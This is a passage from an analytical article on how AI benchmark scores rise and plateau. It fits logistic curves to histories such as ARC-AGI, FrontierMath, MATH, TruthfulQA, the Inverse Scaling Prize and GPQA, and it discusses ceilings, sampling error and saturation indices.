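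The faster speed between November and February is less certain. The dates are accurate only to the month, so a three-month interval could be two months or four, and the speed could be anywhere from 6.6 to 13. A change of harness could also look like a change of speed, as ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. An intermediate record was 48%. The 97.6% score is from the corrected set of problems, and the other two are from the original set.

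With a ceiling of 100% throughout, the logit rises from −2.94 to 3.71 in 14 months, or 5.7 a year, so the rise time is about 9 months. But Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40% for the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI rescales the old scores to allow for this. With a ceiling of 60%, a score of 5% is 8% of the way up, and a score of 48% is 80% of the way up.

| Ceiling of the original set | Logit of 5% | Logit of 48% | Logit of 97.6% | Rise time |
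|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.94 | −0.08 | 3.71 | 9 months |
| 60% | −2.40 | 1.39 | 3.71 | 10 months |

The correction hardly changes the rise time, but it matters a lot for whether progress sped up. At a constant speed, the score would have reached 48% in January 2026 with a ceiling of 100%, or around the beginning of April with a ceiling of 60%. The constant-speed date is evidence of a speed-up only if it is later than the date the 48% was actually reached.

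If the 48% came in May 2026, the uncorrected speeds are 3.4 logits a year before it and 11.4 after it. The corrected speeds are 4.5 and 7.0, so the correction removes much of the apparent acceleration. The remaining increase depends on a single problem. Epoch AI normally scores Tier 4 on 41 problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct. With 39 correct, the second corrected speed would have been 4.8, almost the same as the first.

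The raw scores do suggest that FrontierMath sped up while ARC-AGI-2 slowed down, but only the slowdown is well supported.

Both rises were also faster than the formula predicts. At 13 index points a year, FrontierMath Tier 4 should have taken 1.6 years. It took 10 months, which would require capability to grow by about 26 points a year. The toy model's slope may be too low, mathematics may have improved faster than other skills, or developers may concentrate on the benchmarks they report. Ho and colleagues tested for this last effect by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that major developers had publicized and from ones they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicized ones, about as much as models gain in a few months, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test compared groups of benchmarks, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect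 on a single benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU

On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. Most questions need a written answer, so a floor of zero is a fair approximation. Dating the first score to February 2025 and using a ceiling of 100%, the calculation is

$$k = \frac{0.46 - (-1.87)}{1.58} = 1.47 \text{ per year}, \qquad \text{rise time} = \frac{4.39}{1.47} = 3.0 \text{ years}.$$

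The ceiling is the main source of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor reported major faults in some of the questions. If all those faults were real and no model ever passed the affected questions, the ceiling would be 73%, the rate 2.0 and the rise time 2.2 years. Sampling error is small by comparison because the exam has thousands of questions.

The score hasn't reached 90% of the range under either assumption, so the result is partly a forecast. It presumes that the rest of the rise will continue at the same rate in logits, which would have been wrong for ARC-AGI-2.

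MMLU provides an example from a few years earlier. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), which introduced the benchmark, reported 43.9% for GPT-3 (May 2020). OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. With a floor of 25% and the ceiling of 93.5% implied by MMLU's estimated error rate, GPT-3 was 28% of the way from floor to ceiling and GPT-4 was 90%. The logits of these fractions are −0.97 and 2.16, a gain of 1.1 a year, which gives a rise time of 3.9 years. With a ceiling of 100%, the rise time would be 4.7 years. Both scores are single results that developers reported for very different models, so 3.9 years is a rough estimate.

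### How far to trust two or three points

A logistic curve with a fixed floor and ceiling always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't reveal that the curve is wrong. A benchmark with more recorded scores shows how much this can matter.

Epoch AI has run many models on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems modelled on the AIME contest. In its table, the best score was 1% in March 2023 (GPT-4), 7% in April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo), 10% in July 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B), 47% in September 2024 (o1-mini), 73% in December 2024 (o1) and 91% in August 2025 (GPT-5). As on the AIME itself, the floor is practically zero. Here are the rise times from three pairs of points, all ending with GPT-5:

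| First point | Logits a year | Rise time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 1% | 2.9 | 18 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 7% | 3.7 | 14 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 10% | 4.3 | 12 months |

The score went from 10% to 91% in just over 12 months, so measuring from the earliest starting point overstates the rise time by about half. Progress was slow up to July 2024, at 1.8 logits a year. More than a third of the whole rise then came in a single step to o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. From o1 to GPT-5, progress slowed again to 2.1 logits a year. When progress is this uneven, the average rate depends on how much of the slow early period it includes.

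The position of the points on the curve also matters. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats a benchmark score as a measurement of capability with an error bar. In its FrontierMath Tier 4 example, a score of 50% determines a model's capability to within 0.75 index points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. The post assumes equal noise in all scores, which exaggerates the difference, because scores near the top vary less. Even so, the two ends of a curve are poor places to measure its speed. But moving both points towards the middle leaves less distance between them, so the best pair is often near 10% and 90%.

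FrontierMath Tier 4 is the opposite case, with few problems and both points close to the ends. Sampling error alone gives its 10-month rise time a 95% range of roughly 7 to 17 months. The same calculation for ARC-AGI-2, from May 2025 to July 2026, gives about 8 to 13 months. Neither range accounts for errors in the dates or differences between harnesses.

### The range of rise times

| Benchmark | Scores used | Logits a year | Rise time | Main caveat |
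|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) to 92.5% (July 2026) | 5.1 | 10 months | Speed fell sharply after February 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) to 97.6% (September 2026) | 5.2 | 10 months | Two versions of the problems, both small |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 10% (July 2024) to 91% (August 2025) | 4.3 | 12 months | Up to 18 months from an earlier start |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 records (June 2023 to July 2025) | 2.0 | 2.2 years | Rate depends slightly on the ceiling |
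| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% (early 2025) to 61.4% (September 2026) | 1.5 to 2.0 | 2.2 to 3.0 years | Rise unfinished, ceiling unknown |
| MMLU | 43.9% (May 2020) to 86.4% (March 2023) | 1.1 | 3.9 years | Developers' scores for two models |

The GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME figures are the most reliable, because one evaluator ran all the models. Several of the others rely on isolated headline scores, so getting more than a rough figure would require checking the model, harness and exact date behind each score.

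These cases suggest that the rise takes about 10 months to 4 years. Differences in slope and in how fast capability grows could together explain most of this variation. The slope of ARC-AGI is 2.6 times that of WeirdML, and Ho and colleagues estimate that capability grew roughly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Multiplied together, these factors would make one rise about five times as fast as another.

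The choice of cases in the table exaggerates the trend toward shorter rises, which appear to have gone from four years to less than one. ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 both came out in 2025 with scores near zero, so their scores could finish rising by September 2026 only if the rise took less than about a year and a half. Scores on slower benchmarks from the same year are still rising, and those benchmarks are easy to leave out. Humanity's Last Exam also came out in 2025, and its estimated rise time is longer than that of most benchmarks in the table.

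For the same reason, these six cases don't justify calling any rise time "typical". The middle of the table falls between one and two years, but a different six benchmarks could easily change that. A defensible figure would require choosing benchmarks without regard to how fast their scores rose, and counting each unfinished rise as lasting at least as long as it has so far.

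## Recognising curves that are not S-shaped

The rise times in the last section summarise each history by a single rate in logits per year, which makes sense only if the history is roughly logistic. Plotting the logits against date is a quick check, because histories that aren't logistic show bends, jumps or reversals instead of a straight line.

### The logit test

First convert each record score $y$ into a share of the climb, $p = (y-c)/(L-c)$, using a floor $c$ and ceiling $L$ that come from outside the data. Then plot $\text{logit}(p)$ against release date and give each point an error bar. On a benchmark with $n$ items, the standard error of the logit is

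$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n}}\cdot\frac{L-c}{(y-c)(L-y)}.$$

On GPQA Diamond, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 97.5%, this is 0.60 for GPT-4's 31%, 0.19 for a score of 60% and 0.27 for Grok 4's 87%. A point near either end can therefore lie well off the line by chance. (For a score of zero, a common fix is to add half a success and half a failure, so that 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101, with a logit of −5.3.)

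Three records are enough to test for a bend. Call their logits $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ and their dates $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$. The distance of the middle point from a line through the other two is

$$d = z_2 - \left[w z_1 + (1-w) z_3\right], \qquad w = \frac{t_3 - t_2}{t_3 - t_1},$$

and its standard error is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_2^2 + w^2\,\text{SE}_1^2 + (1-w)^2\,\text{SE}_3^2}$. For ARC-AGI-2's scores of 3.0% (May 2025), 84.6% (February 2026) and 92.5% (July 2026), $d$ is 1.33 and its standard error is 0.39. The bend is more than three standard errors, so sampling is an unlikely explanation.

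A three-point line can also bend because of one unusually strong model, a change of harness or a wrong date. A bend is more convincing if the slope differs before and after it, with several records on each side, and if it remains when another plausible ceiling is used. A jump is one large step with similar slopes before and after. A reversal shows only in a chart of all models or of one model family, because the frontier score is a running maximum and can't fall.

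A curve that fails a test for an S-shape doesn't refute the explanation based on item difficulty. If every item gets easier as capability rises, the score can follow any path that never falls, including a staircase if difficulties are clustered. Only a score that drops as capability rises would directly contradict the explanation. Results for individual items can help identify the cause of a jump or a stall, as can checking whether other benchmarks moved at the same time.

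### ARC-AGI-1: a long flat stretch and a jump

ARC-AGI-1 has two histories, one for general language models and one for systems built to win competitions on it. The table uses a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Date | System | Type | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Language model | 0% | about −5 |
| 2020 | Competition winner | Purpose-built | 20% | −1.39 |
| Early 2024 | Best competition system | Purpose-built | 33% | −0.71 |
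| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Language model | 5% | −2.94 |
| Late 2024 | MindsAI | Purpose-built | 55.5% | 0.22 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, less computation | Language model | 76% | 1.15 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, more computation | Language model | 88% | 1.99 |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | Language model | 53% | 0.12 |
| 2026 | Best language models | Language model | about 98% | 3.9 |

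With language models alone, the score stays near zero for four years and then goes from 5% to 88% in seven months. That is a jump of 83 points, or 4.9 logits, and about nine times its standard error on a set of 100 puzzles. (Other language models released in 2024, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, scored in between.)

The jump is much smaller when the purpose-built systems are included. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, the MindsAI team had reached 55.5% before OpenAI announced the o3 result. The gap between that score and 88% is 32.5 points, or 1.8 logits. The gap to the preview's cheaper run is 20.5 points, or 0.9 logits.

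This comparison also has problems, because competition entries ran under tight limits on computation and on a different hidden set of puzzles. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) argues that the 88% is not comparable with their scores for this reason, and that o3's score at a normal budget is 53%, "impressive but not revolutionary". But the 53% matches the score of the released o3, which ARC Prize described as a different model from the preview, so computation alone can't explain the 35-point gap.

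Comparing the preview's two runs gives a better idea of how much computation contributed. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's successor, estimates that they cost $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. Spending a hundred times as much raised the score by 12 points, or 0.84 logits. That is a sixth of the jump from GPT-4o, so the cheaper run had already achieved most of the jump. But even $200 per puzzle buys a lot of computation, and nobody has published a score for the preview at GPT-4o's cost.

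The jump also depends on including an unreleased model. Epoch AI's slope for ARC-AGI, 0.21 logits per index point, and capability growth of 13 points a year imply a rise of 2.7 logits a year. Starting from GPT-4o's 5%, that rate predicts 22% in December 2024, far below either preview run, and 40% in April 2025. The released o3 scored 53%, which is within sampling error because GPT-4o's 5% represents only about five puzzles. The same rate predicts almost zero for GPT-3 and 98% towards the end of 2026, slightly later than models reached that score. This check is partly circular, because Epoch AI estimated the slope from scores that include ARC-AGI's. Still, the released language models roughly follow an ordinary S-curve, with an unusually long foot because people tested models on the benchmark years before any could solve its puzzles.

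Clustered difficulty is therefore not needed to explain the shape, and some evidence suggests that the puzzles have no single order of difficulty. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* points out that the three best final scores in 2024 averaged 44.5%, which it judges the systems of five years earlier could have reached in combination. If so, different early programs solved different puzzles, and other programs of the time could solve many of the puzzles that the 2020 winner failed.

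A new method did contribute to the competition scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 competition. The successful approach in 2024 was *test-time adaptation*, in which a system searches for a solution or retrains itself on the examples given with each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the top 50 teams all used some form of it and scored above 40%. That makes it the leading explanation for the scores, although comparing the same systems with and without it would give stronger evidence.

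### MATH: a nearly straight climb

MATH came out in March 2021 with 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions. Its answers are numbers or expressions, so the floor is close to zero. These are some of the records that developers reported for a single answer per problem, without outside tools:

| Date | Model | Score | Logits a year since the previous row | The same for a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
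| March 2021 | GPT-2, trained further on mathematics | 6.9% | | |
| June 2022 | Minerva (Google) | 33.6% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 42.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 76.6% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 90.0% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 96.4% | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The last two scores come from a 500-problem subset, but sampling error is far too small to explain the change from 0.5 logits a year to 3 or more.

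A straight line in percentage points curves upwards on a logit chart as it nears the ceiling, which may be why progress seems to speed up three times in a row on the logit chart. The last column shows the rates for a straight line from the first score to the last, which gains 24 points a year. These rates follow the same pattern of fast, slow and then faster. The largest gap between this line and the scores is 12 points, at GPT-4. Krakauer's line, fitted to his own nine records, was off by about 6 points on average if his AIC has the usual form.

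The item-difficulty account predicts a climb like this if difficulties are spread fairly evenly, with no thin tail of very hard problems. MATH's labels fit that description, with 9%, 18%, 23%, 24% and 26% of the test problems at difficulty levels 1 to 5 respectively. If the levels are about equally far apart for a model, the score's rise should speed up a little and then stop abruptly when no problems are left to solve at the hardest level. Nobody knows whether the levels are equally far apart, but accuracy by level for each record-setting model would help to test the idea.

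Reasoning models are the other obvious explanation for the fast progress in late 2024. Krakauer finds that a single score summarising five benchmarks also rises faster from about the middle of that year. MATH is one of the five, so this evidence is not fully independent.

The harness matters at least as much. Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and 50.3% when Google had it answer each problem many times and counted the most common answer. In May 2023, OpenAI reported 78.2% on a subset of MATH by having a second model choose the best of many GPT-4 solutions. If those scores count, progress up to o1-mini slows from 2.0 to 1.4 to 0.7 logits a year, whereas the single-answer history speeds up. A history that starts with single answers and ends with models that reason at length mixes two levels of computation per problem. Part of its acceleration comes from extra computation that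 other researchers had already used in a different form.

### TruthfulQA and the Inverse Scaling Prize: worse before better

On some benchmarks, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones. Researchers found this by comparing models of different sizes, often from the same family and period, so scores fell with model size rather than over time. The frontier score on such a benchmark would look flat, because the smaller model's record would stand until another model beat it.

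*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless, while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. In one model family, the largest version was truthful 17% less often than a version one-sixtieth its size. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human.

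Lin and colleagues argue that larger models scored worse because they are better at imitating the text they learned from, including its mistakes. The way the questions were selected may have exaggerated the decline, but it probably didn't create it. The researchers tested some of their questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate family that wasn't used in the filtering, also got worse with size. And when the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family.

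The scoring rule is a bigger problem. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so a program that always answered "No comment" would score 100%, and a chart of truthfulness alone has no usable floor. Part of the decline occurred because larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time.

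The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find more tasks of this kind. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. Contractors checked a sample of each winning task and agreed with at least 98% of the answers, which rules out wrong answer keys as the main cause. In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, models were told to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending.

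Larger models soon reversed many of these trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. The table gives five of the tasks, with model sizes in billions of parameters. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published scores and leave out one task that isn't scored by accuracy.

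| Task | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens (a step of formal logic) | 100% | 0% | 58% | 76% |
| Hindsight Neglect (judging whether a bet was wise) | 47% | 20% | 45% | 88% |
| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | 41% | 38% | 27% | 60% |
| Memo Trap | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| Redefine (using a symbol in a new sense) | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% |
| Average of ten tasks | 53% | 36% | 40% | 56% |
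| The same without Modus Tollens | 47% | 41% | 38% | 54% |

Modus Tollens accounts for much of the first drop. McKenzie and colleagues note that the correct answer to all its questions is "Yes", so a model that leans towards "No" scores close to zero however well it reasons. The U-shape remains without Modus Tollens but is shallower.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier *distractor task*, such as completing the quotation from memory, whose answer is wrong for the real task. Small models can do neither and guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large ones do the real task. (McKenzie and colleagues apply this explanation to only four of the 11 tasks. They attribute the results on Memo Trap to larger models' stronger tendency to repeat memorised text.) To see how a distractor can produce a U, suppose that every item has two options and that

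$$\text{score} = r + (1-r)\,\frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad d = \sigma(4(C-1)), \quad r = \sigma(4(C-3)),$$

where $r$ is the chance that a model does the real task and $d$ the chance that the distractor catches it otherwise. As capability $C$ goes from 0 to 4 in steps of one, the score is 49%, 25%, 3%, 50% and 98%. Both skills follow S-curves, but the score does not.

This contradicts the item-difficulty account's assumption that a more capable model is never less likely to solve an item. Adjusting the difficulties can't fix the problem, so the account needs a second curve for the distractor, or a negative slope for items that only the weaker models in the comparison tend to pass. Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it directly, but their prompting experiments are consistent with it. With one worked example in the prompt, the curves for the four tasks on which larger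 models had kept doing worse became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, the largest PaLM's accuracy on a task with negated questions rose from 40% to 89%, and all four sizes scored above 99% on Modus Tollens.

The recovery has been uneven. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but scored below chance on Memo Trap, lower than any of the GPT-3 models. On TruthfulQA, WebGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 that looks up answers on the web, was truthful on about 75% of the questions by early 2022. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's makers in January 2025, reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Models trained only to predict text had also stopped getting worse with size, although they scored lower than models of the same general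 ability that had further training.

Those results come from a new version with two options per question, which the makers wrote because the old multiple-choice version had a flaw. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that someone could in theory score 79.6% on the old version without seeing the questions, by applying simple rules to the answer options. One such rule is to pick the odd one out, because several wrong options often paraphrase one another. Scores on the old version could therefore rise over time because models got better at guessing from the options. The makers found little sign that this had happened, since models' scores on the two versions were very closely related.

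### The ARC-AGI-1 competitions: a stall and a restart

The purpose-built systems in the ARC-AGI-1 table depart from an S-curve in a different way than the language models do. The best competition score rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% four years later, then to 55.5% by the end of the 2024 contest, which had started in June. It rose by about 0.17 logits a year for the first four years, then by 0.93 logits in roughly half a year. The 13-point gain over the first four years is only about twice its standard error on 100 puzzles, so the best systems were barely improving in that period.

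The stall can't be a foot like the one in the language-model history, because 20% is far above the floor. A gap in difficulty could have caused it. The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version of the benchmark, reports that this approach dominated for the next three years. Puzzles that needed a missing operation, or too long a combination, would have formed a cluster just beyond what this approach could solve. But that cluster is specific to the approach. Different puzzles are hard for systems that adapt to each puzzle, so a change of method can change the order of difficulty. The account based on a single scale of difficulty doesn't allow for this.

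*ARC Prize 2024* concludes more broadly that progress towards general intelligence stalled from 2020 to early 2024. The competition scores are weak evidence for this. Most of the systems that produced them were search programs, and there was no reason to expect them to improve when language models did. Language models' scores on MMLU had doubled in under three years, but the models were still near the floor on this benchmark, where progress can fail to show in the scores.

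Lack of effort probably contributed as well. The prize pool was $20,000 in 2020, $100,000 in each of two contests in 2022 and 2023, and more than $1 million in 2024. The number of teams grew much less, from 913 in 2020 to 1,430 in 2024, but larger prizes can also attract stronger teams and more work per team. No contest ran in 2021, so the flat stretch partly reflects how rarely people competed. Results are sparse on many other benchmarks too. Of the 3,765 that Ott and colleagues collected, only 51% had results from three or more dates, the minimum needed to see a stall or a bend.

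Counting attempts instead of years removes part of the problem. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) counts attempts in nine fields, including AI, where it covers 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. In every field, new records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. The fields also included scientific discoveries, programming contests and Formula 1 lap times, so uneven progress is common even where there are no test items to be clustered.

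Their model of this pattern mixes occasional fresh starts with small improvements to the current best solution. It gives the chance that the next record takes at least $w$ more attempts as roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+w/n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+w/Q},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts so far and $Q$ the number since the last record. Suppose a benchmark has had 1,000 attempts. If the last record was 50 attempts ago, the chance of waiting at least 500 more is 6%. If it was 500 attempts ago, the chance is 33%. A long drought therefore makes a further drought more likely even when the ceiling is nowhere near. The formula concerns only when records fall, not how large they are, so it can't predict whether a restart will add one point or 20.

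## Working out why a curve has flattened

The ARC-AGI-1 competition scores stalled far below 100%, so that flat stretch was clearly not the top of the curve. A flat stretch at 80% or 95% is harder to interpret. The score may have reached its ceiling, the remaining items may be much harder than the rest, developers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or models may be improving more slowly. Several of these can be true at once, and the score history alone rarely shows which ones.

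### A score at its ceiling

The first check is whether the gap between the best score and the ceiling is large relative to the score's standard error. The best GPQA Diamond score on Vals AI's list is 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions, with a standard error of 1.5 points. With a ceiling of 97.5%, the gap is 2 points, or 1.4 standard errors, so the model may already be at the ceiling.

A score this close to the ceiling is a poor measure of how good the model is. If the model's nine failures include the five questions that an automated auditor judged faulty, it missed four of the 193 sound ones. Its true failure rate on sound questions could then be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%. The ends of that range are more than two logits apart, which is over a year of progress at the speed fitted to this benchmark.

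This check depends on an accurate estimate of the ceiling. SWE-bench Verified looked nearly finished at 80.9% because people had put its ceiling too low. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) risks putting ceilings too high. It measures a benchmark's headroom mostly as 100% minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more, and so treats faulty items as room for improvement.

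### A tail of harder items

The next check is whether strong models fail the same items. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 200 items. If the failures fell at random, the models would have about two in common. If they have 15 in common, those items are either faulty or much harder than the rest, and someone has to read them to find out which. Running a model repeatedly also helps, because an item it solves in three of 20 attempts is within its reach, while one it never solves may be faulty or far too hard.

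*The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that as a benchmark ages, a growing share of its items fails to distinguish between models. If every strong model solves the same 180 of 200 items, any ranking of those models depends on the other 20.

A hard tail can look just like a ceiling. Suppose a benchmark has 80 items of equal difficulty and 20 that are five units harder, all with a slope of 2. If capability starts at the difficulty of the easier items and rises by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 40%, 70%, 79%, 80%, 82%, 90% and 98%. Someone who had seen only the first four scores would think the benchmark obviously had a ceiling of about 80%.

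### A shortage of recent tests

A record can also stand because few people have tried to beat it. Zhu and colleagues counted which benchmarks appeared in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Humanity's Last Exam appeared for 56 models, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) for 47, GSM8K for ten and HumanEval for four. A flat HumanEval curve over that period would therefore be weak evidence about the other 113 models. Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list now has a similar problem, because it can't show a new record by a model that Vals AI never tests.

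A curve can look flat because no one has tested newer models on the benchmark. Researchers can check for this by running the best current model on it, in the harness that produced the last record. A score far above that record would show that the plateau came from a lack of testing.

It is harder to tell whether developers have stopped optimising for a benchmark, because they rarely disclose what they train for. The blogger jyesawtellrickson argues that researchers seldom work on the last few points of an old benchmark because it is easier to publish poor scores on a new one, followed by a big improvement. That would slow progress at the end of the curve even if models could score higher.

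### Slower improvement in the models

If models' progress on a skill has really slowed, their scores on harder tests of that skill should rise more slowly too. By August 2025, OTIS Mock AIME left little room for improvement, but the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 then climbed from near the floor to near the ceiling, so models were still getting better at mathematics.

The harder test has to measure the same skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. That progress wouldn't explain a plateau on chemistry questions. The harder test may also be at its own floor, where improvement doesn't show. And because tests with dramatic gains attract the most attention, it is best to choose the harder test before looking at its recent scores.

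### A study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examines 60 text-based benchmarks to find which properties the saturated ones have in common. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark *stagnated*. The definition doesn't use human performance, because a benchmark can still separate models that are better than people.

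The saturation index uses the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of items $n$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\left[s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)\right]/\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the first and fifth models' scores is small compared with the noise. In the paper, an index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. On MATH-500, the first and fifth scores were 99.2% and 98.2%, which gives $R = 0.30$ and an index of 0.92.

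The usual standard error divides by $n$ inside the square root, but this formula divides by $\sqrt{n}$ there, so a 500-item benchmark gets the standard error of one with about 22 items. The researchers chose this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The last column below shows the index recalculated with the usual formula.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap from first to fifth, in points | Published index | Index with the usual standard error |
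|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Changing the formula alters the benchmarks' labels but hardly affects their order. In the paper's own sensitivity check across all 60 benchmarks, the two versions also produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks kept the same label. The paper's headline result, that 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation, therefore depends heavily on the formula.

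The index also doesn't test the second condition, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. For GPQA Diamond, the paper lists a top score of 87.7% and a fifth-best of 82.9%, which give an index of 0.88 when calculated with the benchmark's 198 questions (the paper mistakenly lists 564). The best score has since risen by almost eight points, although the newer figure comes from a different evaluator. A high index therefore shows that the top scores were close together at one moment, but it doesn't show that they have stopped rising.

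### What predicted saturation

When the researchers analysed nine kinds of properties together, age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. On its own, age had a modest effect. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated.

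Two common safeguards, keeping test sets private and using open-ended instead of multiple-choice questions, made no detectable difference to saturation. Expert-written benchmarks seemed less saturated than others of similar age. The paper gives ARC-AGI as an example, but models have since come close to the maximum score on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The link with test size is partly built into the index. With the same scores, MATH-500's index would be 0.97 if it had 50 items and 0.76 if it had 5,000. More items help to separate models, but this result can't show that they make a benchmark take longer to solve.

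The result for private test sets is based on only four benchmarks. (A copy of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* on a contributor's website gives eight.) Even a result in which none of the four was saturated would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

The researchers suggest that age matters because developers repeatedly optimise for the same target, but they acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause. Older benchmarks were also written for weaker models, so a general rise in capability would saturate them first even if nobody optimised for them. Testing models on new items written to an old benchmark's specification would help separate these explanations. If models did much worse on the new items, exposure to the old ones would be the more likely cause.

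The study also can't show how often benchmarks flatten because people stop using them, since it excluded benchmarks without reasonably up-to-date leaderboards.

### Does a plateau mean that AI progress is slowing?

Marcus's *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024) plotted MMLU scores for OpenAI's models. Scores rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later, added little. Marcus called the plot tentative evidence of diminishing returns. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* later made a similar argument from newer benchmarks. On GDPval, for example, the latest gain, 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, was the smallest so far.

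Piper (2025) responded to such claims in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, arguing that progress had become less visible rather than slower. This is possible if scores follow a logistic curve. The table shows a benchmark with a slope of 1, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. In the steady column, capability rises by one unit every year. In the slowing column, each year's gain is half the previous year's, and in the last column, each year's gain is half a unit larger than the previous year's.

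| Year | Steady | Slowing | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% | 99.9% |

The yearly gains in points shrink in all three columns, even when capability is speeding up, so shrinking gains are not evidence of a slowdown. Judging whether progress has slowed requires converting the gains to logits. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval, a gain of 12 points, or 0.7 logits, in about three months. Whether that is slow depends on the size of the earlier steps in logits, not points.

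The conversion requires a reliable ceiling. If the ceiling were 87.5% instead of 100%, steady growth could match every score in the slowing column to within three points. The conversion also requires enough questions. On a benchmark with 198 questions, the steady column's last step, from 95% to 98%, is less than two standard errors.

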